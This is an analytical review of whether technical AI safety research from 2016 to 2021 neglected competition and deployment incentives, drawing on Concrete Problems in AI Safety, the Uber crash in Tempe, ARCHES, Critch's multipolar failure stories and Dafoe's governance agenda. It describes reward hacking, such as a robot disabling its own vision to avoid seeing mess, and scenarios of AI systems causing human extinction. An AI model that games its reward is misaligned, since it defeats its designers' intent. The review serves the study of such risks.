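# Did technical AI safety neglect competition and deployment incentives, 2016 to 2021?

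## What the dispute is about

Technical AI safety is research on designing, training and testing AI systems so that they do not cause unintended harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, is its best-known early agenda and sets out five problems, all about preventing accidents. Critics have since argued that this focus hid the commercial and strategic pressures that lead developers to take risks. Others answer that a separate field, AI governance, studied those pressures, or that technical researchers treated them as a constraint in their own work. AI governance is research and practice on the norms, laws, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. Dafoe's research agenda for the field has a part on the political dynamics between firms, governments and other actors.

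The dispute concerns the years 2016 to 2021, but the criticism has continued since. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI with earlier technological disasters, faults safety researchers for working on better models and benchmarks when safety also depends on organisations and incentives.

In 2014 two organisations did almost all the work called AI safety: the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research centre at Oxford, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) puts their joint spending that year at $1.75 million, and the spending of more than 50 organisations in 2016 at perhaps $6.6 million. At the end of 2016 MIRI, the largest technical group, had seven research fellows. Google DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of them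 new arrivals, and OpenAI and Google Brain had the equivalent of between half and one and a half. The industry figures are rough and based on conversations.

The organisations that worked on AI risk had little contact with the rest of machine learning. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that was then making AI risk a priority, noted in 2016 that few people at these organisations had substantial experience of mainstream research. Many mainstream researchers thought it far too early to worry about machines more intelligent than people. Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain, wanted to write something that both groups could use. In an interview that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*, he recalled that the machine learning literature on failures was scattered across specialities. He found the warnings of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thought-provoking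 but remote from any system he could test, and he and his co-authors aimed for something between those warnings and the existing literature.

### The paper and its scope

Amodei and colleagues define accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that a badly designed AI system may show in real use. They illustrate their five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- Negative side effects: a robot that gets reward only for moving a box may knock over a vase in its path, because its objective gives the vase no value.
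- Reward hacking: a robot that earns reward for seeing no mess may switch off its own vision, or cover the mess with something opaque.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it cannot ask the people in the office about every object, so it must learn the difference from a limited number of checks.
- Safe exploration: a robot that experiments with ways of mopping should not try a wet mop in an electrical socket.
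- Robustness to distributional shift: a robot that learned to clean on a factory floor may bring methods to an office that are dangerous there.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* sorts its problems "according to where in the process things went wrong". With side effects and reward hacking, the designer has written down the wrong objective. With scalable oversight, the designer knows the right objective, or has a way to judge it, but it is impractical to apply it often. With exploration and distributional shift, the objective is correct, and the harm comes from poor or insufficient data or from a model too limited to learn what it needs. Raji and Dobbe (2024), who criticise the scheme in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, quote the sorting rule and insert "technical AI design" before "process". The insertion is fair, because the scheme covers only what goes wrong between writing the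 objective and the system's behaviour in use. It leaves out the decision to build a robot this year, or to sell it before the tests are complete.

Amodei and colleagues define an accident more broadly than their categories suggest. Their looser definition covers any case where a designer had a task in mind and the system produced harmful and unexpected results. This doesn't restrict the cause, so it would include a half-tested robot that floods an office after a company ships it because a rival is about to launch. A stricter definition in the introduction ties accidents to a wrong objective, carelessness about the learning process, or other implementation errors. The paper doesn't explain why a team might be careless.

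In its discussion of reward hacking, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" looks for general causes that make a good objective hard to write, and rejects the view that bad objectives merely reflect incompetent designers. The causes it finds are technical. For example, a robot sees only part of its surroundings, so its designer has to reward an imperfect measure of cleanliness. The paper also names three trends that make accidents more pressing, all of them in the technology rather than in the market for it: the promise of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), more complex agents and environments, and greater autonomy.

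Money comes up in one place, the problem of oversight, which exists because human attention is expensive. Amodei said in the interview with Conn that a robot that asked about every object would be impractical, and that "no one would sell any robots to do that". He treats the need for a saleable product as a fixed condition that a safety method has to meet.

Amodei and colleagues mostly named the topics they meant to leave out. Much of the dispute concerns a sentence in their introduction, which says that they "strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy" but will discuss "another class of problem". Near the end, under "Related Efforts", they return to the neighbouring topics and give each a one-line question. Under "Abuse", they ask about the use of machine learning to attack or harm people. Under "Policy", they ask how to predict and respond to the economic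 and social consequences of machine learning. Three of the four works they cite on policy are about automation and employment, and the fourth is a law review article on robotics.

So the policy question is how the technology affects society. The paper does not cover the reverse question of how the economy and rivalry between developers affect the technology and the care that goes into it. Judging by their titles, none of its 170 references is mainly about competition between AI developers. Unlike the other omitted topics, such as privacy and fairness, competition between developers has no name, question or set of references in the paper that would help a reader find the people working on it.

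It is unclear how much that shows. Amodei and colleagues call their list brief and say that a thorough overview is beyond their scope. They also chose problems that researchers could run experiments on right away. Most questions about rivalry between firms would have failed that test, however important they were.

The meaning of "safety" in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is less clear. Its five problems all concern accidents, and the six researchers remark in a parenthesis that the mitigation of accident risk is "often referred to as 'AI safety' in public discussions", which describes how other people use the term. In "Related Efforts" they use the word more broadly, placing privacy, fairness and policy under the heading "Related Problems in Safety". The text therefore doesn't support the conclusion that safety is only about accidents, though a reader who knew only the title and the five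 problems could easily draw it. Raji and Dobbe take the AI community's concept of safety to be the prevention of accidents in this sense.

The paper was widely read. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, presented it on Google's research blog as a remedy for a debate that had been mostly "hypothetical and speculative". MIRI told its newsletter readers about coverage in Bloomberg, The Verge and MIT Technology Review. Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called the paper a milestone, and Open Philanthropy recommended it as a guide to the research it would be most excited to fund. Some of this praise came from people with ties to the paper or its authors. Krakovna had commented on it before publication, and four of its six authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. The approval of Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher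 and a vocal sceptic about long-term risk, is better evidence of the paper's reach. Amodei told Conn that a news article had quoted Etzioni as saying, "These are the right people asking the right questions."

### Accident, misuse and structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse had become a prevailing approach. Accident risk is harm from a system that behaves in ways its designers did not intend. Misuse risk is harm from people who use a system for unethical ends, such as forging a video to disrupt an election. They proposed adding structural risk, which arises from the incentives and competitive setting in which people build and use AI, or from AI's effect on that setting. In an example of the latter, AI that helps one state track another's missile submarines could push both towards war in a crisis, even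 if every system worked as intended and nobody misused one.

Deployment incentives belong to the first kind. They are the commercial, career or strategic rewards for releasing or using a system early, whether or not it is safe.

These categories overlap, as *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* points out. The robot that floods an office because its maker hurried can be classed as an accident, based on what the machine did, or as a structural failure, based on why the maker hurried. People in the field also disagree about the word "accident". In an online discussion titled *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one side held that harm from negligence is no accident. The safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. He thought it was the word "structural" that excused everyone, because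 it suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault.

The overlap matters when counting how much work there was on incentives. In 2016, Open Philanthropy sorted AI risks into misuse, accidents and "other", which included the loss of jobs to automation. Its one sentence on competition warned that institutions "racing" to deploy powerful systems might take too few precautions. That sentence appears under accidents, so a count based on category labels would miss it.

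### Three meanings of neglect

Someone who says that technical AI safety neglected competition and deployment incentives may mean that nobody worked on them, that people did too little work on them, or that the focus on accidents drew people away from work they would otherwise have done on them. These three claims need different evidence.

The claim of absence is the easiest to refute, since one dated counterexample is enough, but it is hard to decide what counts as one. Open Philanthropy published its sentence about racing before *Concrete Problems* came out, so the idea was already circulating among people close to the paper. However, a sentence only mentions the subject, and evidence that someone worked on it would have to be a model, a study, or a position whose holder was employed to think about it.

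To show that the field under-weighted incentives, a critic needs a measure of the attention they got and a standard for how much they should have got. Papers, money and staff can be counted, but people will disagree about the standard. One usable standard is Open Philanthropy's three criteria for choosing causes: how important a problem is, how neglected, and how tractable. In 2016, Open Philanthropy found almost everything about AI risk neglected, and it wanted both more technical work on accidents and more institutions to study strategy and policy. The largest technical group had seven research fellows, and the count for reward hacking was low too, so a low count for incentives proves little. The critic has to show that incentives got a smaller share of the field's attention than their importance and tractability justified.

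Amodei's test was whether enough people in the field as a whole wanted to think about social impacts. He told Conn that "research is a process of specialization", and he had no objection if even a large part of the field left social impacts to others. He thought that too few people had wanted to think about them a year before they spoke.

The diversion claim is that the accident lens, the habit of analysing AI risk mainly as accident risk and so looking for causes in the system's design, drew people away from work on incentives. Establishing this would require finding researchers or funders who had the ability and some inclination to work on incentives but chose otherwise because of how the field described its task. Their own accounts of the choice would help, as would a comparison with groups that never adopted the lens. One would also have to rule out more ordinary explanations, such as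 that people trained in machine learning chose work that suited their training. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Open Philanthropy suggested in 2016 that good progress on accidents might free attention for misuse, in which case the focus on accidents would eventually have helped with misuse too.

A low count is therefore compatible with no diversion, if the missing work would not have happened anyway. Diversion could also have occurred even if many people in the field still worked on incentives.

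### Who counts as technical AI safety

All three claims also depend on whose work one looks at. In 2016, technical safety research came from teams inside companies (DeepMind, OpenAI, Google Brain), from academic groups, many of them on grants from the Future of Life Institute, and from MIRI, the only non-profit that AI Impacts counted as doing technical research. If one defines the field by subject matter, the claim of absence is nearly true by definition, and therefore uninformative. A paper on why companies cut corners is not about the design of AI systems, so it falls outside the field whoever wrote it.

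A wider definition can just as easily settle the question the other way. AI Impacts included every organisation with an explicit aim of reducing the existential risk from superintelligent machines, so it counted strategy research, most of it at FHI, as part of AI safety. Under that definition, work on incentives could count as AI safety too. The same count excluded people in near-term AI policy and mainstream computer scientists who worked on verification and control for other reasons, so it can't show whether engineers of self-driving cars thought about commercial pressure.

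It is more informative to look at what the people and organisations that did technical safety research also wrote, funded or said about competition. Some cases are still ambiguous. FHI, which Amodei and colleagues cite for technical work on how AI systems might learn human preferences, was also the main centre for strategy research. OpenAI, as Conn introduced it in 2016, worked on both safety and the social implications of AI. A paper on racing from either organisation could be evidence that technical researchers cared about incentives, or only that they had colleagues who did.

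## The view that the focus on accidents hid the incentives behind them

Critics of the focus on accidents accept that badly designed systems cause harm, but they object that explaining the harm by the design alone leaves out why somebody built the system that way or released it in that state. Policy scholars, researchers who study deployed AI and some technical safety researchers have all made this objection, though they direct it at different people and support different claims of neglect.

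### The last step in a causal chain

According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, people who think in terms of accidents and misuse tend to look only at the last step in the chain of causes that leads to a harm. That step is the person who used the technology in a case of misuse, or the system that misbehaved in an accident. The remedies they think of therefore apply to that step: ethical guidelines for engineers and users, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culpable individuals. The chain is often much longer, and a government could intervene at many earlier points.

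Zwetsloot and Dafoe ask whether the risk would have fallen much if one agent had behaved differently. An analyst of misuse imagines a malicious person with other motives or without access to the technology, and an analyst of accidents imagines an engineer with more patience, competence or caution. Someone taking a structural perspective assumes that in many situations neither change would make much difference, because another person in the same position would face the same pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

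The structural perspective covers causes that run in two directions. In one direction, AI can change the setting in which people compete. A historical parallel is the European railway system before the First World War, whose interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Historians still argue over how much this contributed to the war, but any contribution came from railways that were working as intended. AI might have a similar effect on cyber operations. If it helps attackers more than defenders, states will have more reason to break into each other's networks before a crisis starts.

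The competitive setting also affects AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, on autonomous weapons. Work knew that such weapons carry a serious risk of accidents, but he still expected the United States to adopt them if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". More careful engineers would not remove that pressure. Within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can change the incentives of every company at once, but no comparable authority can do this for states.

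This argument is limited evidence about technical AI safety because Zwetsloot and Dafoe were writing for AI policy analysts, in a publication on law and national security. They call the existing discussions of accidents and misuse useful and want analysts to add a structural perspective. They advise bringing in social scientists and historians, and spending more time on shared norms and institutions. They do argue that the structural perspective gets too little weight, but the shortage they describe is of social scientists who study AI. They say social scientists have been slow to take up the subject, with some exceptions, mainly in economics. They do not accuse machine learning researchers of choosing the wrong problems, or say that the focus on accidents drew anyone away from work on incentives.

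### The Uber crash in Tempe

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example of competitive pressure is a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), nine months after Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article.

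The report describes technical failures that an analyst of accidents would study. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle, and switched back and forth several times. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking into the car's path.

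The car's software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that second, the hardest braking the software allowed could no longer prevent a collision. The system was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

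These are design faults, and Uber corrected them. The revised software keeps an object's history when its label changes, allows for jaywalkers, and brakes without the delay. In Uber's simulation of the same events, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that early commentators who blamed a brittle vision system missed the real problem. On their account, the car detected the woman early enough for emergency braking to save her, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the unit.

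The NTSB's evidence supports only part of this. The car did detect something in good time, but it did not recognise a coming collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, so the commentators were right that perception had failed. The car also had two separate braking functions, and Uber gave the investigators a technical reason for restricting each:

- Uber's own system held off braking because the company was worried about false alarms, which would send the car into extreme manoeuvres for no reason. Business Insider's *The self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian* quotes a similar explanation from an NTSB report: "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".
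- Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies said that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and that the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands.

A fear of false alarms is compatible with a fear of looking bad, since a car that brakes hard for no reason makes a poor impression. However, none of the NTSB's findings mentions competitors or the chief executive, so the evidence for a competitive motive comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account and the reporting behind it.

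Later work on the Volvo system is better evidence of priorities. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors, and its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on which system's braking commands should take priority. The incompatibility was real, but the companies could solve it, and Uber had tested on public roads without doing so.

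Uber's staffing change is the clearest example in the report of trading safety for speed. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. Uber then put a tablet in each car and gave both jobs to one person. Uber told investigators that the change let it run more test vehicles, and that the tablet had made logging simple enough for one operator. The NTSB concluded that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a safeguard.

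The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone had distracted her, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB found that Uber's unit had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators ineffectively and doing too little about the complacency that sets in when people monitor a machine, all of which it attributed to an "inadequate safety culture". The unit employed over 1,000 people but had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. The other contributing factors were that the pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired and that Arizona oversaw testing insufficiently. The NTSB made six recommendations, none of them about software. It asked federal and state authorities to vet companies' safety plans, and Uber to finish setting up a safety management system.

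The one-agent test gives different results for this crash and for the risk of similar crashes. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, so in this case one person's behaviour made the difference. But the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it seldom checked the videos, so replacing one operator would have done little to reduce the risk of such a crash.

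That second answer is the structural one, but most of the structural causes it covers were inside Uber or in Arizona's regulations. The Tempe case is strong evidence that the causes of an AI accident can lie well outside the system's design, but weaker evidence that rivalry between developers was among those causes.

### The 2016 problems and real failures

In a 2020 workshop paper, Raji and Dobbe, then at the AI Now Institute, compared the 2016 agenda with real failures. For three of the agenda's five problems, they found real cases that fitted the definition and asked what the definition left out.

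Raji and Dobbe chose the Uber crash and a fatal Tesla crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016 to illustrate the problem of safe exploration. Both companies were learning from cars on public roads, which exposed other road users to the experiment. Tesla's Autopilot had failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden it but had come to rely on it too much, and the NTSB criticised Tesla's way of checking that drivers stayed engaged. Uber's operator could also have taken over at any time. A researcher who asked only whether a human could interrupt the system would have found that this safety feature worked in both cars, even though people failed to use it properly. However, Raji and Dobbe overstate the NTSB's finding on Uber when they say it declared the company's safety culture the cause of the crash. The NTSB treated the safety culture as the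 source of the contributing factors.

Raji and Dobbe's example of negative side effects is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. It exposed subscribers' private viewing records, and some of them sued. Netflix stood to gain from the data release that harmed its customers, whereas the office robot breaks a vase because its designer forgot to give the vase any value. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have been so willing to compromise if US law did not protect video records unusually strongly. They add that screen addiction, which carries less legal risk, had not meaningfully changed companies' decisions. This account of a company weighing its own gain against harm to other people, with the law affecting the result, is as close as they come to discussing deployment incentives.

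They matched scalable oversight with IBM's Watson, which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center spent $62 million over five years trying to turn into an adviser on cancer treatment. Privacy law prevented the system from using patient records, so it based its advice on official guidelines and published studies, which made it slow to adapt. When regulators approved a strikingly effective new drug on results from only 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, doctors' guidelines for lung cancer changed, but Watson's recommendations stayed the same because four cases were too few to affect a system of that kind. The project closed before any physician trusted the tool enough to use it on patients. The case shows how a poor substitute for the real objective can ruin a product, but the doctors' caution worked, and commercial pressure did not push an unsafe system into use.

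Raji and Dobbe conclude that safety researchers should study mistakes in everyday engineering as well as flaws in theory, derive their problems from real cases, and give a say to everyone a system affects. The paper repeatedly discusses corporate power, but none of these three lessons is about competition between developers. Raji and Dobbe chose the cases themselves, one or two for each problem, and call the work an initial investigation. The cases can show that the 2016 definitions sometimes miss important causes, but not how often.

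They also say that current work on AI safety often neglects engineering practice, but the gap they found in the taxonomy does not establish this. The taxonomy lists problems that its authors thought machine learning researchers could solve, so it isn't evidence of what anyone else was working on, or of whether a specialist in safe exploration could have done anything useful about Uber's staffing.

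*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* makes the imbalance harder to measure. If structure is a perspective that one can take on any risk, it makes no sense to ask what share of effort "structural risk" should get. One can still ask how much changing incentives would reduce a particular risk compared with other measures, but Raji and Dobbe do not make that comparison.

### Critics within technical safety

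The criticism most relevant to technical research came from people who did that research. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) sorts research by the number of people and the number of AI systems involved. In "single/single delegation", one human stakeholder hands a task to one AI system. The stakeholder can be an institution if it is united enough to act as one person. Critch and Krueger report that much of the technical research people cite on catastrophic risk, under labels such as "AI safety", deals mainly with this case.

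Critch and Krueger do not expect the single/single case to last, a view they call the multiplicity thesis. Suppose a team learns how to make one powerful system do what one client wants. Outsiders will try to get a share of control, and the team may split over how to use the system. The team will have an economic incentive to sell copies, and other research groups will have reasons to build their own. Before long many people will be using many systems, and safety methods designed for one client and one system may no longer be enough.

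The thesis matters for choosing what to research because companies will fund some safety work and not other work. A company has its own reasons to make a product do what the buyer wants. Amodei, for example, remarked that nobody would sell a robot that kept asking questions. A company has much less reason to pay to prevent harm that arises from everybody's products together. Critch and Krueger quote a similar point from a 2007 paper by Matheny, who called extinction risks market failures because no individual sees a benefit from paying to reduce them. If that is right, a researcher free of commercial pressure does more good by working on problems that involve many developers and many systems. But the argument depends on companies solving the single-system problem in time, and a researcher who expects them to fail has good reason to keep working on accidents.

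Critch and Krueger also deal with racing directly. They list ways someone might deploy an AI system that humanity could not survive, sorted by what the developers knew and intended. They then identify underlying social conditions that make such a deployment more likely, starting with unsafe development races, in which competing teams divert resources from safety to get ahead. Teams in a race are more likely to miss a dangerous flaw, and security against theft or accidental release is harder to build in a hurry. A military group that is losing might deploy its system deliberately. A year earlier, Zwetsloot and Dafoe had called for analysis that traced longer causal chains of this kind.

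ARCHES is therefore a counterexample to the claim that such work was absent, at least from 2020. It was written by technical AI researchers, including Critch, a former research fellow at MIRI who has listed "mitigating race dynamics between companies and nations" among his research interests. ARCHES also suggests that technical work could affect incentives, since research teams might have less reason to race if several parties could oversee an AI system jointly. Of its 29 research directions, 12 concern the single/single case, and the other 17 involve several systems or stakeholders.

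Critch and Krueger give only conditional support to the claim that the field under-weighted these incentives. On the optimistic view they describe, people will coordinate their use of powerful systems without new technical tools, much as governments agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer 14 years after scientists discovered the harm. On the pessimistic view, people will struggle to coordinate. Their example is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which came from the interaction of competing traders' algorithms. Critch and Krueger do not choose between the two views. They argue that researchers should prepare solutions before anyone needs them, but they call this a value judgement, so an optimist could read ARCHES and see no misallocation. They also do not present single/single research as a diversion, because they expect its results to help with the more complicated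 cases.

In November 2020, Critch published another essay on research priorities, but it gave no concrete stories of how extinction might come about. Critch (2021), *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published that March, tells stories in which humanity dies out because of AI although no single person, organisation or machine is the cause. A robust agent-agnostic process is one that continues much the same whichever agents carry out its parts, as wars and economies often do. In one story, automated companies trade with each other until they form a network that needs nothing from outside, and competition to produce keeps the network going whichever firms belong to it. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, argued in a comment (as tkgilbert) that it makes more sense to examine the whole market, including its monopolies, regulators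 and unions, than the conduct of particular firms.

In these cases, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test would show that changing one agent makes no difference. A critic of the essay asked how that could be so if each firm's AI served its owners. A firm with such an AI could also automate fully, join the network and produce at close to maximum efficiency, and the critic asked when it would start to use its resources against its shareholders' interests. If it never would, the danger comes from systems that fail to do what their owners want, which single/single research already addresses. Critch's stories support the charge that researchers under-weighted incentives only if many systems can do fatal damage together while each serves its owner well.

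### Does "accident" excuse the developer?

Krueger returned to the subject in 2023 with *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. He thinks most of the existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. Hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, but many people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. In his view, "misuse" wrongly implies a villain, and "accident" wrongly implies that nobody could have known. He objects most to treating the two words as if they covered everything.

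Several readers did not understand "accident" that way. John Wentworth associated the word with a painfully obvious risk that nobody had mitigated, which he took to be the usual pattern in industry. Steven Byrnes pointed out that the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame. The Tempe investigation supports their reading. The NTSB published it as a "Highway Accident Report", and its investigators looked beyond the car's design, tracing the causes to a driver's phone, a company's management and a state's approval process.

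Krueger conceded that Rohin Shah had "a good point" about Boeing, which people blame for the 737 MAX accidents. He then gave a better reason for objecting to the word "accident". If people think of AI disasters as accidents, he argued, they will conclude that developers only need to be more careful, and overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful. This reason holds even if the word excuses no one, because people can hold Boeing fully responsible and still not ask what led it to run the risk.

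Krueger did not direct the complaint at the 2016 paper. He thought the distinction between accidents and misuse had probably been "a useful simplification in that context", where the aim was to show that misuse was not the only danger. He also remarked that even Yudkowsky's stories of doom are full of race dynamics and teams cutting corners on safety, which is evidence against the idea that the safety community had never thought about competition.

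Krueger's claim that the accident framing leads people to the wrong solutions comes closest of these criticisms to a claim of diversion. To support it, he would need cases of people whose work or decisions the framing had changed. When Byrnes asked him for specific examples of writing in which the word "accident" had done harm, Krueger replied that the problem came up regularly but that he could not point to one specific conversation.

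## The view that a division of labour emerged

Defenders of technical AI safety reply that a field can leave a subject to other people without neglecting it. Engineers can study why a robot knocks over a vase, but social scientists are better equipped to study why a company would sell that robot anyway. Similarly, a chemist who designs toxicity tests isn't accused of ignoring the rivalry between drug companies when she leaves it to economists and regulators. On this view, Amodei and colleagues did not neglect competition and deployment incentives in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, because they stated their scope and supported work on what lay outside it.

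Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, draws the sharpest line between technical safety and governance. He leaves the technical questions to safety researchers and asks governance researchers to help ensure that the people building advanced AI have, among other things, suitable goals and incentives and enough time. A footnote adds that the two fields can serve as "exclusive (and exhaustive)" categories for the work needed to build beneficial AI. He also advises researchers to choose questions partly by comparative advantage, a criterion that would favour a specialist in reward hacking continuing to work on it.

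This defence depends on whether researchers in the other field were working on the problem, and whether their findings reached the people who build and release systems. In June 2016, a reader of *Concrete Problems* would have had trouble finding researchers who studied competition between developers.

### How the governance half grew

FHI already had researchers working on strategy, and had published a race model in 2013, but nobody had yet organised the subject into a field. The first new institution was the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded in September 2016 as a forum on good practice. It later admitted charities, academic groups and OpenAI. It gave competitors a place to talk about safety, but had no power over what its members released.

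At Oxford the work grew around Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale. In 2017 he told a conference in Boston that the world urgently needed research on AI "grand strategy". He finished a first draft of his agenda that July and published the full version in August 2018. Shortly before publication, he told 80,000 Hours in the interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* that almost a dozen people at FHI had recently come together as the Center for the Governance of AI, later known as GovAI. He also took the subject to technical researchers in *Governing the AI Revolution*, a set of slides for the machine learning conference NIPS. The slides defined the governance problem and answered common misunderstandings, such as the belief that anyone who studies a technology's risks must think it harmful on balance.

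Even so, Dafoe described the field as "in its infancy" in the *GovAI Annual Report 2018*. Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute funded both his work and technical safety research, so the division of labour partly reflected what funders wanted. In January 2019 Georgetown University opened the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre in Washington. Its founding director was Jason Matheny. Critch and Krueger later quoted his 2007 argument about extinction risks as market failures. GovAI left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent non-profit.

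People in the two fields knew each other. In his agenda, Dafoe thanks Amodei and Chris Olah, who wrote *Concrete Problems* with four others, as well as the safety researcher Jan Leike and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. He names Amodei and Leike among the people he owes most. The acknowledgements show that leading technical researchers contributed in some way to the document that laid out the governance field, though not what each of them contributed.

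In the structural critique of 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe also thank OpenAI and FHI for institutional support. Among the people who gave helpful input, they name Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, who both worked on policy at OpenAI. A company with a large technical safety team had therefore helped two political scientists argue that thinking only about accidents and misuse was too narrow. That is hard to reconcile with the view that technical researchers had never heard the argument or wanted to keep it out.

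The dates support this view less well. The governance agenda was published two years after *Concrete Problems*, and for most of that time the governance side of the division consisted of a few people and a draft.

### What Dafoe's agenda covers

Dafoe defines a technology race as a competition in which being ahead of rivals brings large gains. Competitors in such a race will give up other things they value, including safety, transparency and accountability, to improve their chances. He particularly worries that a race would erode caution before deployment. A high degree of that caution, he suggests, may be close to both necessary and sufficient for safety.

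Dafoe then turns the worry into research questions. One is whether races become more dangerous as the leader's margin shrinks. He finds this plausible but cites an economic model in which a race is most intense when the competitors are far apart. He also asks whether a leading team can know how far ahead it is, whether it could keep its lead by closing off its research, and what alliances might form.

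Dafoe proposes six conditions that make international cooperation to escape a race more likely: a strong shared interest in agreement, a trusting relationship, consensus on what an agreement should contain, easy verification, little danger from a partner who cheats, and little temptation to cheat. He thinks AI compares badly with other domains on the last four. It might do better on the first if the parties come to see that unrestricted racing could destroy them.

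Some of his most relevant questions are in the chapter on AI safety rather than the one on races. There he asks for a "safety production function", which would describe how much safety a developer gets for a given amount of money, computing power, talent and testing time. Ordinary institutions may cope if safety reduces performance only a little and small gains in performance bring small rewards, but governments may need far more radical measures if safety reduces performance a lot and being slightly better than a rival brings very large rewards.

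Dafoe divides opinion on that cost into three groups. Optimists think a developer could prevent catastrophe for an extra 1 to 10 per cent of development cost, a middle group puts the figure at 10 to 100 per cent, and pessimists put it above 100 per cent. People in the middle group also disagree about incentives. Some believe companies already have good reason to be safe, or will have it after a few accidents bring lawsuits and regulation. Others expect profit, power and overconfidence to deprive developers of the patience they need. The percentages are opinions Dafoe found among people in the field, not measurements, but they show that deployment incentives were clearly on the governance agenda by 2018.

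### Rivalry between companies and rivalry between states

Critics can still object that the new field focused on races between states rather than between companies. Dafoe begins by imagining a leading AI lab that concludes a big push could give it superhuman capabilities in strategic domains within 6 to 24 months, and he also asks how to keep "firms and countries" from racing. But he discusses race dynamics in his chapter on international security, and his remedies rely on treaties between states. The mildest is an international agency that sets safety standards. A stronger agency would also judge violations and authorise sanctions, as the World Trade Organization does, and a still stronger one would enforce its own rulings. The strongest would control the dangerous technology itself, like the atomic authority that diplomats proposed after the Second World War.

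By contrast, Dafoe's chapter on the international economy has one question about how AI companies compete, with the example of whether they patent their innovations or keep them secret. Dafoe explains this order of priorities in the same chapter. He thought economic questions mattered most in scenarios where AI did not yet bring a strategic military benefit. Once it did, he expected the logic of international security to dominate or at least heavily shape those questions.

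Dafoe's talks had the same emphasis. The summary of one, which had the same title as his NIPS slides, gave one example of a dangerous dynamic between actors, "an international arms race". CSET also started from national security. Dafoe and CSET both offered little that a product manager could use to understand how a launch date affects safety testing.

Defenders can fairly reply that much of the reasoning about races applies no matter who is racing, and Dafoe himself asks what difference it would make if the leading team were a state. Work on companies was also under way by 2019, when Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors had two papers forthcoming on self-regulation that would comply with antitrust law and on agreements to share the gains from winning. Still, the fullest treatment of commercial rivalry from these years came from inside an AI developer.

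### The OpenAI Charter

OpenAI and DeepMind each employed both technical safety researchers and policy researchers, and DeepMind set up a unit for ethics and society in 2017. The division of labour was most likely to work in companies like these, because the two groups shared an employer and could reach the people who decided on releases.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter dealt with competition directly. OpenAI says it is concerned that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". By AGI it means highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even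 chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

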